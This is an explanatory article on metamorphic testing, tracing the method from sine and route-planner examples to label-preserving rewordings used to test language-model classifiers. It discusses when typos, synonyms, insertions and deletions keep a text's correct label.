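# Metamorphic testing of language models: label-preserving text changes as test oracles, and how to validate a fidelity filter

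## The oracle problem and the idea of metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing is a method for finding faults in software when the correct output is unknown or impractical to find out. The tester runs a program on one input, alters that input in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, runs the program again and compares the two outputs. If the outputs aren't related as expected, the program is wrong on at least one of the inputs. Three computer scientists described the method in 1998, with examples from searching, graphs and linear algebra. Testers now also apply it to language models, the programs behind chatbots and many text classifiers. They usually reword a text in a way that should preserve its correct label, and count a changed answer as a fault.

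### Programs without an answer key

Testing a program means running it on chosen inputs and judging whether the outputs are correct. A test oracle is any procedure for making that judgment. For example, a tester of payroll software can work out the tax on one salary by hand and compare it with the program's output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues, traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. It also defines a perfect oracle, the "ground truth", which gives the right verdict on every run, but acknowledges that nobody can have one except in the most trivial cases.

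The oracle problem is that for many programs, even a rough oracle is hard to find. Sometimes no oracle exists at all. In 1982 Elaine Weyuker wrote about "non-testable" programs, including those written "in order to determine the answer in the first place". Engineers would not need a new flood simulation, for example, if they already knew what it should predict. In other cases an oracle exists in principle but takes too long to run. A tester could check a route planner by listing and measuring every path between two points, but the number of paths grows exponentially with the size of the network (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2018, *Metamorphic Testing*), so the check is impractical for a large network.

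Testers have tried various substitutes. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on the subject from 1978 to 2012. The largest group, 317 of them, relies on a formal specification of what the program should do, which most projects lack. Another 245 derive an oracle from other sources, such as an earlier version of the program. One early idea of this kind was the pseudo-oracle, a second program that a different team writes for the same job. If the two programs disagree, at least one of them is wrong. This works, but the software has to be written twice. When nothing else is available, a person reads the outputs one by one, and that work limits how much anyone can test. Metamorphic testing also uses a derived oracle, but it compares a program only with itself.

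### What a passed test is good for

Metamorphic testing began with the question of whether "successful" test cases, the ones a program passes, are really useless. It was not originally an answer to the oracle problem. Testing can show that faults are present but never that they are absent, so a pass seemed uninformative, and testers usually set it aside.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed using a test that the program has passed to design the next one. They assumed that the program still contained faults, and built the new test from the old input and its output. They called the approach metamorphic because new tests evolve from old ones. Their first example is a program that finds a key in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Suppose it correctly finds the key at position *k*. The tester then searches for the entries on either side, which should be at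 positions *k* − 1 and *k* + 1. In the report's faulty version, the program skips one entry whenever it moves to the upper half of the list. The first search happens not to trigger the fault, but the searches for the two neighbours expose it.

In that example, the tester still knows exactly what to expect from each new test. In other examples in the report, the tester knows only how two outputs should be related, and the report's conclusion describes this use of the method, without an oracle, as particularly interesting. Chen and Tse (2021), in *New Visions on Metamorphic Testing after a Quarter of a Century*, recall that the method soon became better known for this use than for its original purpose. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, mention earlier work that checked numerical programs against mathematical identities, and credit the 1998 report with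 extending the idea from identities to relations of any kind.

### The procedure, with a sine function

The standard illustration is a program that computes sines. Given the input 12 (in radians), it returns −0.5365. Is that right? Few people could say without a second sine program that they trust. Chen and Tse make the difficulty plainer by imagining a program that returns 99 decimal places. But anyone who remembers some trigonometry knows that sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) for every *x*, and this is enough to build a test:

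1. Choose an input, here 12, run the program and record the output, −0.5365.
2. Compute the second input from the first: π − 12, or about −8.8584.
3. Run the program on the second input.
4. Compare. The two outputs should be equal, apart from rounding.

Suppose the program treats its input as degrees, a common mistake. It then returns 0.2079 for 12 and −0.1540 for π − 12, and the test exposes the fault. If the program instead gets the sign wrong, it returns 0.5365 for both inputs and the test passes. Satisfying the relation is necessary for a sine program to be correct, but not sufficient. Catching the sign error requires another relation or a known value, such as sin(π/2) = 1.

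The vocabulary for all this is fairly settled. The original test input, 12, is the source input. The new input that the tester makes from it, π − 12, is the follow-up input. The function that the program is meant to compute, here the true sine, is the target function *f*, and the program itself is *P*. A metamorphic relation is a property linking two or more inputs of the target function and their correct outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write it as an implication, which for two inputs reads:

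*R*ᵢ(*x*₁, *x*₂) ⇒ *R*ₒ(*f*(*x*₁), *f*(*x*₂))

If the inputs satisfy the relation *R*ᵢ, then the correct outputs satisfy the relation *R*ₒ. For the sine function, *R*ᵢ is *x*₂ = π − *x*₁ and *R*ₒ is equality. To run the test, one substitutes the program *P* for *f* and counts it as a violation if the outputs don't satisfy *R*ₒ.

A violation counts as evidence against *P* because the relation is true of *f*. If the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ and the outputs of *P* do not satisfy *R*ₒ, then *P* must differ from *f* on at least one of the two inputs, though the violation does not show which one. This argument holds only if the inputs satisfy *R*ᵢ, which is easy to ensure in the sine example because it only requires subtracting 12 from π correctly.

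### The same procedure on a graph

The second classic example, also from the 1998 report, is a route planner. The program takes a network of points joined by links of known length, together with a start and an end, and should return the shortest path between them. If every link can be travelled in both directions (an undirected graph), the shortest distance from *a* to *c* equals the shortest distance from *c* to *a*. The follow-up input is therefore the source input with the start and end swapped.

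Chen and colleagues give an example of a program with a realistic fault. As it explores the network, it should keep the smaller of the old distance to each point and the newly found one, but it always overwrites the old distance. Suppose the network is a triangle, with links of length 1 between *a* and *b*, 2 between *a* and *c*, and 4 between *b* and *c*. Starting from *a*, the program first notes a distance of 1 to *b* and 2 to *c*. It then visits *b*, the nearer point, finds that *c* is 1 + 4 = 5 away by that route, overwrites the 2, and returns 5. Starting from *c*, it notes a distance of 2 to *a* and 4 to *b*, goes straight to *a*, and returns 2. The two answers differ, so the test finds a violation without anyone having to list the paths.

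The tester should compare the lengths of the paths, not the paths themselves, because two different routes may both be shortest. The relation may not hold if the network contains one-way links, because they can make the way back longer. A tester who overlooks such a link could report a fault in a correct program.

Metamorphic relations need not involve numbers or equality. For instance, adding a word to a search query should never increase the number of results. Segura and colleagues tried this on Google and got about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing", as expected. Simple relations can be useful too. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues describes one that uncovered more than 100 faults in two widely used C compilers. Metamorphic tests also found new faults in three of seven small programs that testing researchers had been studying for twenty years.

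### A film review, classified twice

A program that labels film reviews as positive or negative might receive this line: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." No formula defines the target function here. The correct output is the label that competent readers would give under the task's instructions, presumably negative for this line. A tester makes the follow-up input by replacing three words: "The characters, cast in impossibly engineered circumstances, are fully estranged from reality." The replacements don't change the reviewer's opinion of the film, so the label should stay the same.

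Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) produced this pair in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, using a program that searches for word replacements that change a classifier's answer. The classifier under attack, an older type of neural network, labelled the first line negative and the second positive. In the vocabulary above, the first line is the source input, the second is the follow-up input, *R*ₒ is equality of labels, and the changed label is a violation.

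Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, popularized this kind of test in language research under the name "invariance test", and explicitly took the idea from metamorphic testing. In one of their tests, they changed the place names in tweets sent to airlines, because a complaint about a flight to Denver is still a complaint if the flight goes to San Jose. Cho and colleagues searched the literature back to 1998 and found no paper before 2018 that met their criteria for metamorphic testing of language systems. By mid-2024, they could collect 191 distinct relations from 44 papers.

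Metamorphic testing is attractive mostly because it avoids the cost of labelling. Text is plentiful, but labels are expensive because a person normally has to read each text and make a decision. Manino, Rozanova and colleagues (2022), in *Systematicity, Compositionality and Transitivity of Deep NLP Models*, note that developers train language models on huge amounts of unlabelled text but still test them against labelled examples. A metamorphic relation can be tested without labels. The same researchers built more than 112 million test pairs from 10,605 film reviews, far more than annotators could label. Each test adds one neutral sentence to both reviews in a pair and checks that the model still ranks the same review as more positive.

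Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, adds a reason that has grown stronger as models have improved. A company that once had to collect labelled examples to train its own classifier can now write instructions for a ready-made model, which leaves it with no labelled examples for testing. Published benchmarks, even good ones, rarely resemble the texts that the company's customers send.

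When a model follows written instructions, its input consists of the instructions and the text to be judged. Cho and colleagues keep the instructions identical in both runs and alter only the text, because a changed answer might otherwise come from the changed instructions. In one of their examples, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. After a paraphrase, GPT-4 switched from "neutral" (the second sentence might or might not be true) to "entailment" (it must be true). The comparison showed only that the two answers could not both be right. The researchers had to read the sentences to establish that the first was correct.

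### Where the analogy with the sine breaks down

Even that much holds only if the paraphrase preserved the label. The sine test is trustworthy because subtraction gives its second input, π − 12, but no such formula exists for rewording a text. In the film review, replacing "contrived" with "engineered" changes the meaning slightly, because "engineered" is closer to neutral. The review stays negative because the characters are still estranged from reality. If the rewording program had also changed "estranged from reality" to "free of reality", some readers might have taken the line as praise for a fantasy film, and "positive" would have been a defensible answer from the classifier.

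Whether a change is harmless also depends on the task. Changing "The movie was good" to "The movie was great" strengthens the praise, although *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models* (Karanam and Bhargav, 2026) gives it as an example of a synonym replacement that leaves the meaning unchanged. If the task is to classify the text as positive or negative, the change is label-preserving, meaning that the correct label for that task stays the same. If the task were to predict a rating from one to five stars, the correct answer could well move from four to five. Meaning-preserving is a stricter requirement, because the change must leave what the text says unchanged, whatever the task.

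Jin and colleagues checked how often their rewordings kept the label. They mixed 100 reworded film-review sentences with the originals and asked people to classify them all. The labels for the original and reworded versions agreed in 92% of cases. Some of the remaining 8% may reflect ordinary disagreement, since people do not always agree about unchanged sentences either. In other cases, the rewording may have changed the correct label, so a change in the classifier's answer would not be an error.

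Metamorphic testing is meant to avoid the need to know the correct label, but checking whether a test pair is valid is itself a question about correct labels. A source input and follow-up input form a valid pair only if their correct labels stand in the relation that the test assumes. For a reworded review, this means that both versions have the same correct label. This is probably easier to check than the label itself, because a reader with two nearly identical sentences only has to notice whether anything relevant has changed. But every pair has to be checked, and people don't have time to read millions of them. If a pair is wrongly accepted as valid, the test can report a violation that is not the model's fault. Terragni names two ordinary causes of such false alarms: a misspelling that changes the meaning, and a paraphrase that drifts from the original.

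## What makes a metamorphic relation valid

The sine test never raises such false alarms, because sin(*x*) = sin(π − *x*) follows from the definition of the sine. The standard definition of a metamorphic relation requires this kind of guarantee. Chen and colleagues define it as a necessary property of the target function *f* over two or more inputs and their correct outputs, meaning a property that a tester can logically deduce from *f*.

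A metamorphic relation must be deduced from *f*, the function the program should compute, and not from the program *P* itself. If a sine program always returns the same value for *x* and −*x*, it has a fault, because sin(−*x*) = −sin(*x*). A tester who derived a relation from that behavior would write a test that the faulty program passes.

The relation must also link at least two inputs. Every sine lies between −1 and 1, so a sine program that returns 1.3 is certainly wrong. But Chen and colleagues don't count this bound as a metamorphic relation, because it concerns one input at a time.

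### Relations of other forms

Most relations in use have the form *R*ᵢ ⇒ *R*ₒ introduced above. *Test Adequacy for Metamorphic Testing* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) explains that a relation splits into these two parts only if the tester can make the follow-up input without looking at the program's output for the source input. For example, suppose a route planner returns a shortest path from *a* to *b* that passes through *c*. The shortest distances from *a* to *c* and from *c* to *b* should add up to the distance from *a* to *b*, but this relation doesn't split, because the tester can't choose *c* before seeing the path. Only seven of the 191 language relations that Cho and colleagues collected don't fit the form *R*ᵢ ⇒ *R*ₒ. In one, the tester removes from a document every sentence that has the same label as the whole document, and expects the document's label to change.

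The output relation can be something other than equality, as the search-query example showed. Equality is the most common relation in the language catalogue, followed by difference. For example, adding a negation to a sentence should change the answer. Other relations specify the direction of the change, such as a review's predicted sentiment becoming more positive when the tester adds a positive sentence.

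### What a violation proves, and what a pass leaves open

If a relation is necessary, a violation proves that the program is wrong on at least one of the inputs, but doesn't show which one. This hardly matters to a tester who only wants to know whether the program has a fault, but it matters a great deal to someone who has to repair the program or decide which answer to use. Chen and colleagues describe a workaround that links an input to several others through different relations and prefers the output of an input that is involved in no violation. They acknowledge that this can discard a correct output and keep a wrong one.

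A pass proves much less, because a classifier that answers "positive" to every text satisfies every relation that requires equal labels. Real models can also pass by making the same mistake on both the original and the changed text. Cho and colleagues had correct labels for their source inputs, so they could count how often this kind of test missed an error. In their inference task, 59% of the tests passed with a correct source answer, and another 23% passed with a wrong one. More than a quarter of the passes involved an error that the test did not catch.

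Using more relations helps, but Chen and colleagues doubt that anyone could list all the necessary properties of a function, and even a complete list might not amount to an oracle. Chen and Tse add that testing can't establish that a program satisfies even one relation on all inputs, which would take a proof. Suppose someone proves that a program always satisfies *P*(*kx*) = *k* × *P*(*x*) for every nonzero whole number *k*, and that the target function has the same property. If *P*(2) is correct, then *P*(4), *P*(6) and so on must also be correct, even if nobody has run them. No one can offer such a proof for a language model and all the paraphrases of a text, so a correct answer to one wording doesn't guarantee a correct answer to another.

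### False alarms and missed faults

A metamorphic test can err by failing a correct program or by passing a faulty one. Ayerdi, Terragni and colleagues (2023), in *GENMORPH*, define both errors precisely, because their tool searches for relations automatically and needs a way to score the candidates:

- A false positive is a pair of inputs that satisfy *R*ᵢ and for which both of the program's outputs are correct, but the outputs break *R*ₒ.
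- A false negative is a pair of inputs together with a faulty version of the program. The faulty version gives a wrong output for at least one of the inputs, but the test passes.

Their running example is a program that raises a whole number *k* to the power *e*. The relation "lowering the exponent by one changes the result" holds for 2⁸ and 2⁷, which are 256 and 128, but not for 1⁸ and 1⁷, which are both 1. A correct program can therefore fail the test, which is a false positive. The relation also produces false negatives. When the researchers deleted one line of the program, it returned 2 for 2⁸ and 8 for 2⁷. Both answers are wrong, but the test passes because they differ. A better relation is that *k* to the power *e* − 1 equals *k* to the power *e*, divided by *k* (for any *k* other than 0). The faulty outputs violate it because 2 divided by 2 is 1, not 8.

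Ayerdi and colleagues look for relations with no false positives and, among those, the ones with the fewest false negatives. False positives come first because a person has to inspect every alarm, which is expensive. Their tool treats the existing program's outputs as correct, which suits a developer who wants to know whether the next version behaves differently. But if the existing program has a fault, the tool may find a relation that describes the faulty behavior, so a person has to check that each relation describes what the program is supposed to do.

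### How close a few relations come to an oracle

Experiments can measure how many faults a set of valid relations misses. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, used five Java programs of 153 to 929 lines, including one that multiplies matrices and one that packs items into knapsacks. A tool produced 4,733 copies of these programs, each with one planted fault. Computing students with no practical testing experience had three hours of training, then 90 minutes per program to write as many relations as they could. The trainers discarded 11 invalid relations and kept 99.

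The researchers scored the relations against two benchmarks, both using the same 1,000 random inputs. A score of 0 means that the relations found no more faults than a tester who notices only crashes, and a score of 1 means that they found as many as a tester with an oracle, in this case the correct version of the program. Using all the relations for a program gave scores from 0.96 to 1.18. (Scores above 1 are possible because the follow-up inputs were not among the 1,000 random ones.) On average, three to six relations were enough to reach 0.9, depending on the program. Single relations varied widely. Of the 99, 19 scored at least 0.9 on their own and 14 scored below 0.1.

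The three-to-six result comes from relations that the researchers picked arbitrarily, although the study's conclusion and later summaries attribute it to "diverse" relations. The researchers tested diversity separately. Four assessors grouped similar relations, and the researchers compared sets drawn from different groups with random sets of the same size. The diverse sets found significantly more faults in three of the five programs, and their results varied less from set to set in all five. Diversity therefore does seem to help, but less than the usual summary suggests.

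Liu and colleagues use an analogy with polynomials to explain why so few relations should be enough. If a program should compute one polynomial but computes another, the two can agree at no more points than the higher of their degrees, so almost any input will expose the difference. Similarly, a faulty program is unlikely to satisfy several unrelated properties of the correct one. This is only an intuition, and it assumes that programmers' mistakes produce something close to the intended function. It is hard to say whether errors in a trained language model also stay close to the intended function.

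Liu and colleagues point out that their programs were small, with clear specifications, and that the results may not carry over to other kinds of software. The results are also hard to apply to language models because the experiment was not designed to measure false alarms, which are the main worry with reworded text. The trainers could usually spot an invalid relation in less than a minute by reading it, and the correct programs satisfied all the relations that remained, so the experiment measured how many faults valid relations miss.

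### Relations that hold by construction

Among complex systems, compilers come closest to letting the tester guarantee the relation. A compiler translates a program into instructions a machine can run, so the input to a compiler test is itself a program. The obvious relation is that equivalent programs should still be equivalent after compilation. But it is hard to generate programs that look different and do the same thing, and to check that they do.

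In 2014 Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, avoided both problems by requiring the two programs to agree only on one chosen input. For example, suppose a billing program has a line that applies a discount to orders over 100. The tester runs it on an order of 40 and records which lines run. The discount line doesn't, so the tester can delete it without changing the bill for that order. The tester then compiles both versions and runs them on the order of 40. If the bills differ, the compiler has translated at least one version wrongly. The two versions should give different bills for an order of 150, but that is acceptable because they only have to agree on the order of 40.

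Deleting a line that never runs on the chosen input can still expose a fault, because the compiler has to translate the program for every possible input, and the line may affect how it optimizes the rest. Testers used this relation to find the 100-odd compiler faults mentioned earlier. *TorchProbe* (2023) applies the idea to deep learning compilers, but adds code instead of deleting it. The tester wraps some statements in a condition that is always true for the chosen input, so they should run as before.

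Even these tests are not valid for every program, because C leaves the result of some operations undefined, such as reading past the end of an array, and two correct compilations may then behave differently. In *Finding Compiler Bugs via Live Code Mutation*, Sun, Le and Su therefore count a test program as valid only if it exposes no undefined behaviour.

Label-preserving changes differ from meaning-preserving ones in a similar way. A reworded review can change in meaning as long as it keeps its label for one task, just as the shortened billing program doesn't have to work for every order. But the compiler tester has a record of which lines ran, and there is no such record of which words a reader's judgment depended on.

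### Relations that hold only under conditions

Many relations are true for most inputs and false for a few. *Bug or not Bug?* (Duque-Torres, Pfahl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a toy calculator that adds, subtracts and multiplies two numbers from 0 to 9. One relation is that multiplying both inputs by a constant greater than 1 should increase the result. For addition, this fails only when both inputs are 0. For multiplication, it fails whenever either input is 0, which caused violations in 11% of the paper's tests. For subtraction, the result increases only if the first input is greater than the second. The calculator had no fault, so all these violations were false alarms.

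Duque-Torres and colleagues propose finding such conditions automatically. Their method runs the program on random inputs, records which ones violate the relation, and searches for rules that separate the violations from the rest. If a relation fails every time, they assume it doesn't apply to that function. But these rules describe where the *program* breaks the relation, and the target function may not break it in the same places. If the calculator had a fault that affected only negative results, the method could record the fault as an exception to the relation. The researchers ask a tester to look for obvious faults before accepting the rules, but this brings back some of the manual judgment they hoped to save. Someone testing a language model could make the same mistake by dropping a relation just because the model often violates it.

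A safer approach is to state the condition in advance. In *Datamorphic Testing*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2018) attach an "applicability condition" to every transformation. For example, they add glasses to a photograph to test whether a face recognition system still recognizes the person. They note that this makes no sense for automated passport control, where travellers have to remove anything that obscures the face. Whether the same altered photograph is a fair test therefore depends on the task.

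Alternatively, the tester can weaken the output relation. If the calculator's result only has to "not decrease", the relation holds for addition and multiplication on all the inputs that Duque-Torres and colleagues used, including the zeros. Subtraction would still need a condition. But the weaker relation catches fewer faults. A broken calculator that always returns 7 would fail the original relation but satisfy the weaker one. Similarly, a tester who isn't sure that "superb" and "great" deserve the same star rating could require only that the rating doesn't fall when "superb" replaces "great".

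### Relations that express what users expect

So far, a relation has counted as valid only if it follows from the target function. Under the heading "Anything You Can Imagine", Chen and Tse note that researchers now also use relations to express what users expect of a system, to set criteria for choosing between systems, and to help people understand software that lacks a thorough specification.

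The change began with violations that were not caused by programming errors. Chen and colleagues describe tests of a *k*-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new item by a vote among the *k* most similar stored items. Users said that the order in which the possible labels are listed should not affect the result. The program violated this relation because the algorithm itself doesn't have the property. For instance, if a vote is tied, an implementation might choose the label listed first. On the strict view, the relation was invalid and the violation was a false alarm, but on the wide view, the test usefully showed that the algorithm doesn't do what its users assume.

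On the wide view, a violation shows that the system's behaviour conflicts with an expectation, but not which of the two should change. Sometimes the system should change. Researchers who tested search engines had no access to the companies' algorithms, so they wrote relations from the users' point of view. Chen and colleagues report that developers could confirm some of the violations as software faults or design flaws. In other cases the expectation is unreasonable, or holds only for typical inputs.

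The two views are easier to reconcile if we distinguish the function users want from the algorithm the developers chose. An expectation can be a necessary property of that function even if the algorithm doesn't have it. A violation then proves that the program doesn't compute the function users want. But this works only if the expectation holds for every input the test covers, and users who state an expectation have rarely checked that it does.

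### When readers define the correct answer

A text classifier fits neither view neatly. Its target function is how readers label text, so a claim that some relation is a necessary property of that function is a claim about how people read. Testers can't deduce from a formula or algorithm that a rewording preserves the label. They need evidence about readers, which can include their own knowledge of the language and can support the claim very well.

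Cho and colleagues point out that in ordinary software, the description of a relation and its implementation are usually identical, because an instruction such as "negate the number" needs no interpretation. If a false alarm occurs there, the relation must be wrong. In language testing, they write, a relation "serves more as a guideline". To implement "replace keywords with unrelated terms", a programmer must decide which words are keywords and which terms are unrelated, and different programmers will produce different tests.

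To infer that a model is at fault from a changed answer, a tester needs three premises:

1. The transformation did what it should, so the two texts really satisfy *R*ᵢ.
2. The relation holds of the labelling, so whenever two texts satisfy *R*ᵢ, their correct labels satisfy *R*ₒ.
3. The tester compared the outputs correctly, so the model's answers really break *R*ₒ.

If all three premises are true, the argument for the sine program applies, and at least one of the model's answers must be wrong. This conclusion doesn't follow if any premise is missing.

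Cho and colleagues give examples of each kind of failure. The transformation went wrong when a program that was supposed to introduce a small spelling mistake changed "What is the capital of Chile?" to "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a reader may not be able to decipher. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review is a valid synonym replacement, but it may raise the correct score if the task is to rate sentiment on a scale, so the relation doesn't hold for that task even though the transformation worked. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in the question "What's the tallest building?", however, is harmless.

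The comparison can fail when the model answers in free text. A model asked how Charles I and Charles II were related may reply "son" once and "successor" the next time, and both are acceptable. It may also say in two different ways that it doesn't know. Cho and colleagues used a small language model to score how similar two answers were, and treated answers scoring above 0.8 as equivalent. They chose that threshold after inspecting preliminary results. Terragni observes that such a score "effectively becomes part of the oracle", which means that a tester who relies on it is testing two models at once. Testers can avoid this problem by having the model choose from a fixed list of labels, which they can compare exactly.

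*LLMORPH* (2026), a short paper on the testing tool, reports a manual check of a sample of more than 900 violations. Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms, and the proportion of false alarms ranged from none to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Invalid pairs can also hide errors. Take a task with two labels and a test that expects them to stay the same:

| Correct labels | Model's answers | Test result | Wrong answers |
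|---|---|---|---|
| negative, negative | negative, negative | pass | none |
| negative, negative | positive, positive | pass | both |
| negative, negative | one of each | violation | one |
| negative, positive | negative, positive | violation | none |
| negative, positive | positive, negative | violation | both |
| negative, positive | the same label twice | pass | one |

In the top half of the table, the pair is valid, so every violation reveals an error. In the bottom half, the rewording has changed the correct label, so a model that labels both texts correctly fails the test, while a model that gives both the same label passes. A test set with many such pairs can make the worse of two models look more robust.

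Defining *R*ᵢ more carefully moves the uncertainty from one premise to another without reducing it. If a tester defines the second text as whatever a certain program produces by replacing words with entries from a list of synonyms, a computer can confirm that the texts satisfy *R*ᵢ. But the relation is probably false, because some of those replacements will change the label. If the tester instead defines *R*ᵢ as "the two texts have the same correct label", the relation is true by definition, but only a reader can tell whether a given pair satisfies *R*ᵢ.

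A fidelity filter discards follow-up texts that seem too different from the source. With a filter, *R*ᵢ becomes "the program produced the second text and the filter accepted it". A computer can still check this condition, and the relation is more likely to hold than without the filter. The improvement depends on how many of the accepted texts kept their label, which only readers can establish.

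## Choosing text transformations that keep the label

A filter can discard a bad follow-up text but can't repair it, so the choice of transformation matters a lot. No transformation suits every task. For example, one that works for question answering may ruin a test of grammar.

### Preserving the meaning and preserving the label

Some labels depend only on what a text says, such as whether an accident report mentions an injury. For these labels, a change that preserves the meaning exactly also preserves the correct label, so the original and changed texts form a valid test pair. Some changes in meaning are also acceptable. For example, changing a broken arm to a broken leg alters the meaning, but the report still mentions an injury.

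Other labels also depend on wording. If the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, formal or offensive, even an exact paraphrase can change the correct answer. "He died" and "He croaked" report the same event, but only the first belongs in a formal letter. In *METAL*, a framework for testing language models, Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) show that replacing a few words with synonyms can change whether a model classifies a text as toxic, and they treat this as a weakness of the model. It may be, but the correct toxicity label can depend on which synonym the writer chose.

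The table below shows how four small changes to an invented review, "A great film, and only 90 minutes long", affect the correct answer for four tasks.

| Change | Positive or negative? | How many stars? | Formal or informal? | How long is the film? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "great" becomes "superb" | same | may rise | same | same |
| "film" becomes "flick" | same | same | may change | same |
| "90" becomes "95" | same | same | same | changes |
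| "only" disappears | same | same | same | same |

Dropping "only" changes the review's meaning by removing the hint that a short film is a good thing, but none of the four labels depends on that hint.

Researchers often write "semantics-preserving" when they mean label-preserving. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much small changes to benchmark questions lower a model's score. It calls a change semantics-preserving if the expected answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to answer it. This definition suits the benchmark's purpose, since a user who makes a typo still wants the same answer, but it concerns the label for one task. *Phrase-level Textual Adversarial Attack with Label Preservation* (Lei, Cao and colleagues, 2022) explicitly separates the two ideas, arguing that a reworded text must keep the label people would give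 it and that similarity to the original doesn't ensure this.

### Why "nearly the same" is not enough

Few rewordings preserve meaning exactly, and even a small change in meaning can change a text's label. Suppose readers score each review from −10 to 10 and call it positive if it scores above 0. If a rewording can move the score by at most 2 points, a review at 7 will stay positive, but a review at 1 may not. Nobody knows these scores for real reviews, but the example shows why the same replacement can keep the label in one text and change it in another.

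Chen and Besenk (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, give a borderline example. They replace "superb" with "good" in "The acting was superb, but the plot was weak". The original already mixes praise and criticism, and with the praise weakened, some readers would probably call the new version negative. In another of their examples, "A boring and predictable movie" becomes "A plain and predictable movie". This also weakens a word, but the sentence has no praise to offset the criticism, so the label is much safer.

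Searching for rewordings that change a model's answer makes this problem worse, because the answer is easiest to change on mixed reviews, where readers are also least sure of the label. The violations found this way may therefore include more invalid pairs than a random sample of rewordings would.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it changes the meaning. Changing one letter turns "The service is not good" into "The service is now good". *perturber* (2026), a tool that rewords questions, uses a language model for its larger rewrites. For some kinds of rewrite, the typical edit distance was about half the maximum possible, yet a second model usually classified the rewritten question as equivalent to the original.

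### Typos

Typos are a popular transformation because real users make them and readers can usually understand the text anyway. In *An LLM Can Fool Itself*, Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) had a language model rewrite film reviews to make GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, misclassify them. One review begins "less dizzying than just dizzy" and complains that the trip is over before it starts. The rewrite only added a third "z" to "dizzy", and GPT-3.5 changed its answer from negative to positive. No reader would change their answer because of that typo, so this violation is clearly a model error.

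A typo can fail by making a word unreadable, as "apitpul" did for "capital" in the example from Cho and colleagues. It can also produce a different real word. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) changes "I'm so tired" to "I'm so tried". Readers can recover the intended word here because the new sentence makes little sense. Typos are dangerous when the new sentence does make sense, as when "not" becomes "now", because readers have no sign that a word is wrong.

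Romanou and colleagues therefore keep typos out of equations and mathematical expressions. A few of their spelling and spacing changes still went wrong, for example when splitting the words in "greater than" obscured a comparison. The number of typos also matters. By default, each word has a 50% chance of receiving one. If accuracy falls as typos increase, part of the fall may come from questions that people would also struggle to read.

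### Synonyms

Synonym replacement is less safe than it looks, because few pairs of words are interchangeable everywhere. Synonyms most often differ in intensity. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, illustrates synonym replacement by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". The labels in this example are positive, neutral and negative, and the change moves the review further from neutral, so it should stay positive. Weakening the word is riskier. "Good" can become "decent" and then "passable", which is close to neutral even though each step is small.

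If the model returns a score from 0 to 1, even a small increase in intensity, such as replacing "great" with "superb", may correctly raise the score, for example from 0.85 to 0.92. A test that requires equal scores would report this as a fault.

Words also have several senses, and a synonym from a thesaurus may match one the writer didn't mean. If "riot" is replaced with "disturbance" in "The film is a riot", the sentence is no longer praise. A replacement program that takes the surrounding words into account will avoid some of these mistakes, but it may choose a word that fits the sentence and changes its meaning.

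Synonyms cause particular trouble in inference tasks, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. For example, the hypothesis "A woman is running" follows from the premise "A woman is running for the bus". Many synonym lists would accept "sprinting" as a replacement for "running", but replacing it only in the hypothesis changes the correct label from "entailment" to "neutral", because sprinting is a particular kind of running and the premise doesn't say how fast she is going. A model that changes its answer is therefore right. Replacing the word in both sentences would have kept the label the same.

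Negation reverses the direction of entailment. "Nobody is running" implies "Nobody is sprinting", but "Nobody is sprinting" doesn't imply "Nobody is running". A rule that allows more general words and forbids more specific ones will therefore fail in some sentences.

### Inserted and deleted words

Inserting a word works best when the word adds almost no meaning. One review in the study by Xu and colleagues compares a film to the Iditarod, a dog-sled race across Alaska that lasts for days, and says that the film "just felt like it did". The rewrite changed this to "just simply felt like it did", and GPT-3.5 called the review positive, even though "simply" doesn't make it any more favorable.

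Chen and Besenk insert words that are more likely to change the label, taken from texts that the classifier had misclassified. One of their examples changes "It provides a fresh perspective" to "It provides a fresh, albeit terrible, perspective". The new sentence expresses a different opinion, so a classifier that switches from positive to negative is probably responding correctly. Their automatic filter would still accept the pair, because both of the pair's scores fall within the thresholds they chose.

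An insertion can also preserve the label but produce a sentence that nobody would write. For one crude insertion method in the same study, human judges found that 81% of the texts kept their label but only 22% were fluent. A violation on such a text may be a real error, but its importance depends on whether the system will receive similar text.

Deleting words without changing the label is hard because a sentence's logic often depends on short words. Romanou and colleagues found that deleting "of" or "to" can make a relation between quantities ambiguous. For instance, "The price rose to 20 dollars" becomes "The price rose 20 dollars". Programs often delete stopwords, the common words that a search engine can ignore, but many standard stopword lists include "not". Deleting a less obvious negation can also reverse the meaning. Without "hardly", the complaint "The plot is hardly original" becomes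 a compliment.

Hyun and colleagues classify removing sentences, adding random words, and replacing words with synonyms as semantics-preserving. Removing a sentence may be reasonable in a long document that makes the same point many times, but in a three-sentence review, the deleted sentence may be the only one that contains an opinion.

### Appended text and changed order

Appending text leaves the original words unchanged, which makes the test easy to run and inspect. One review used by Xu and colleagues calls a film "corny, schmaltzy and predictable" but also "kind of heartwarming". The rewrite added a meaningless username, "@kjdjq2", and GPT-3.5 changed its answer from positive to negative. The review is mixed, so the model may have had low confidence in its first answer, but the username does not justify a different label.

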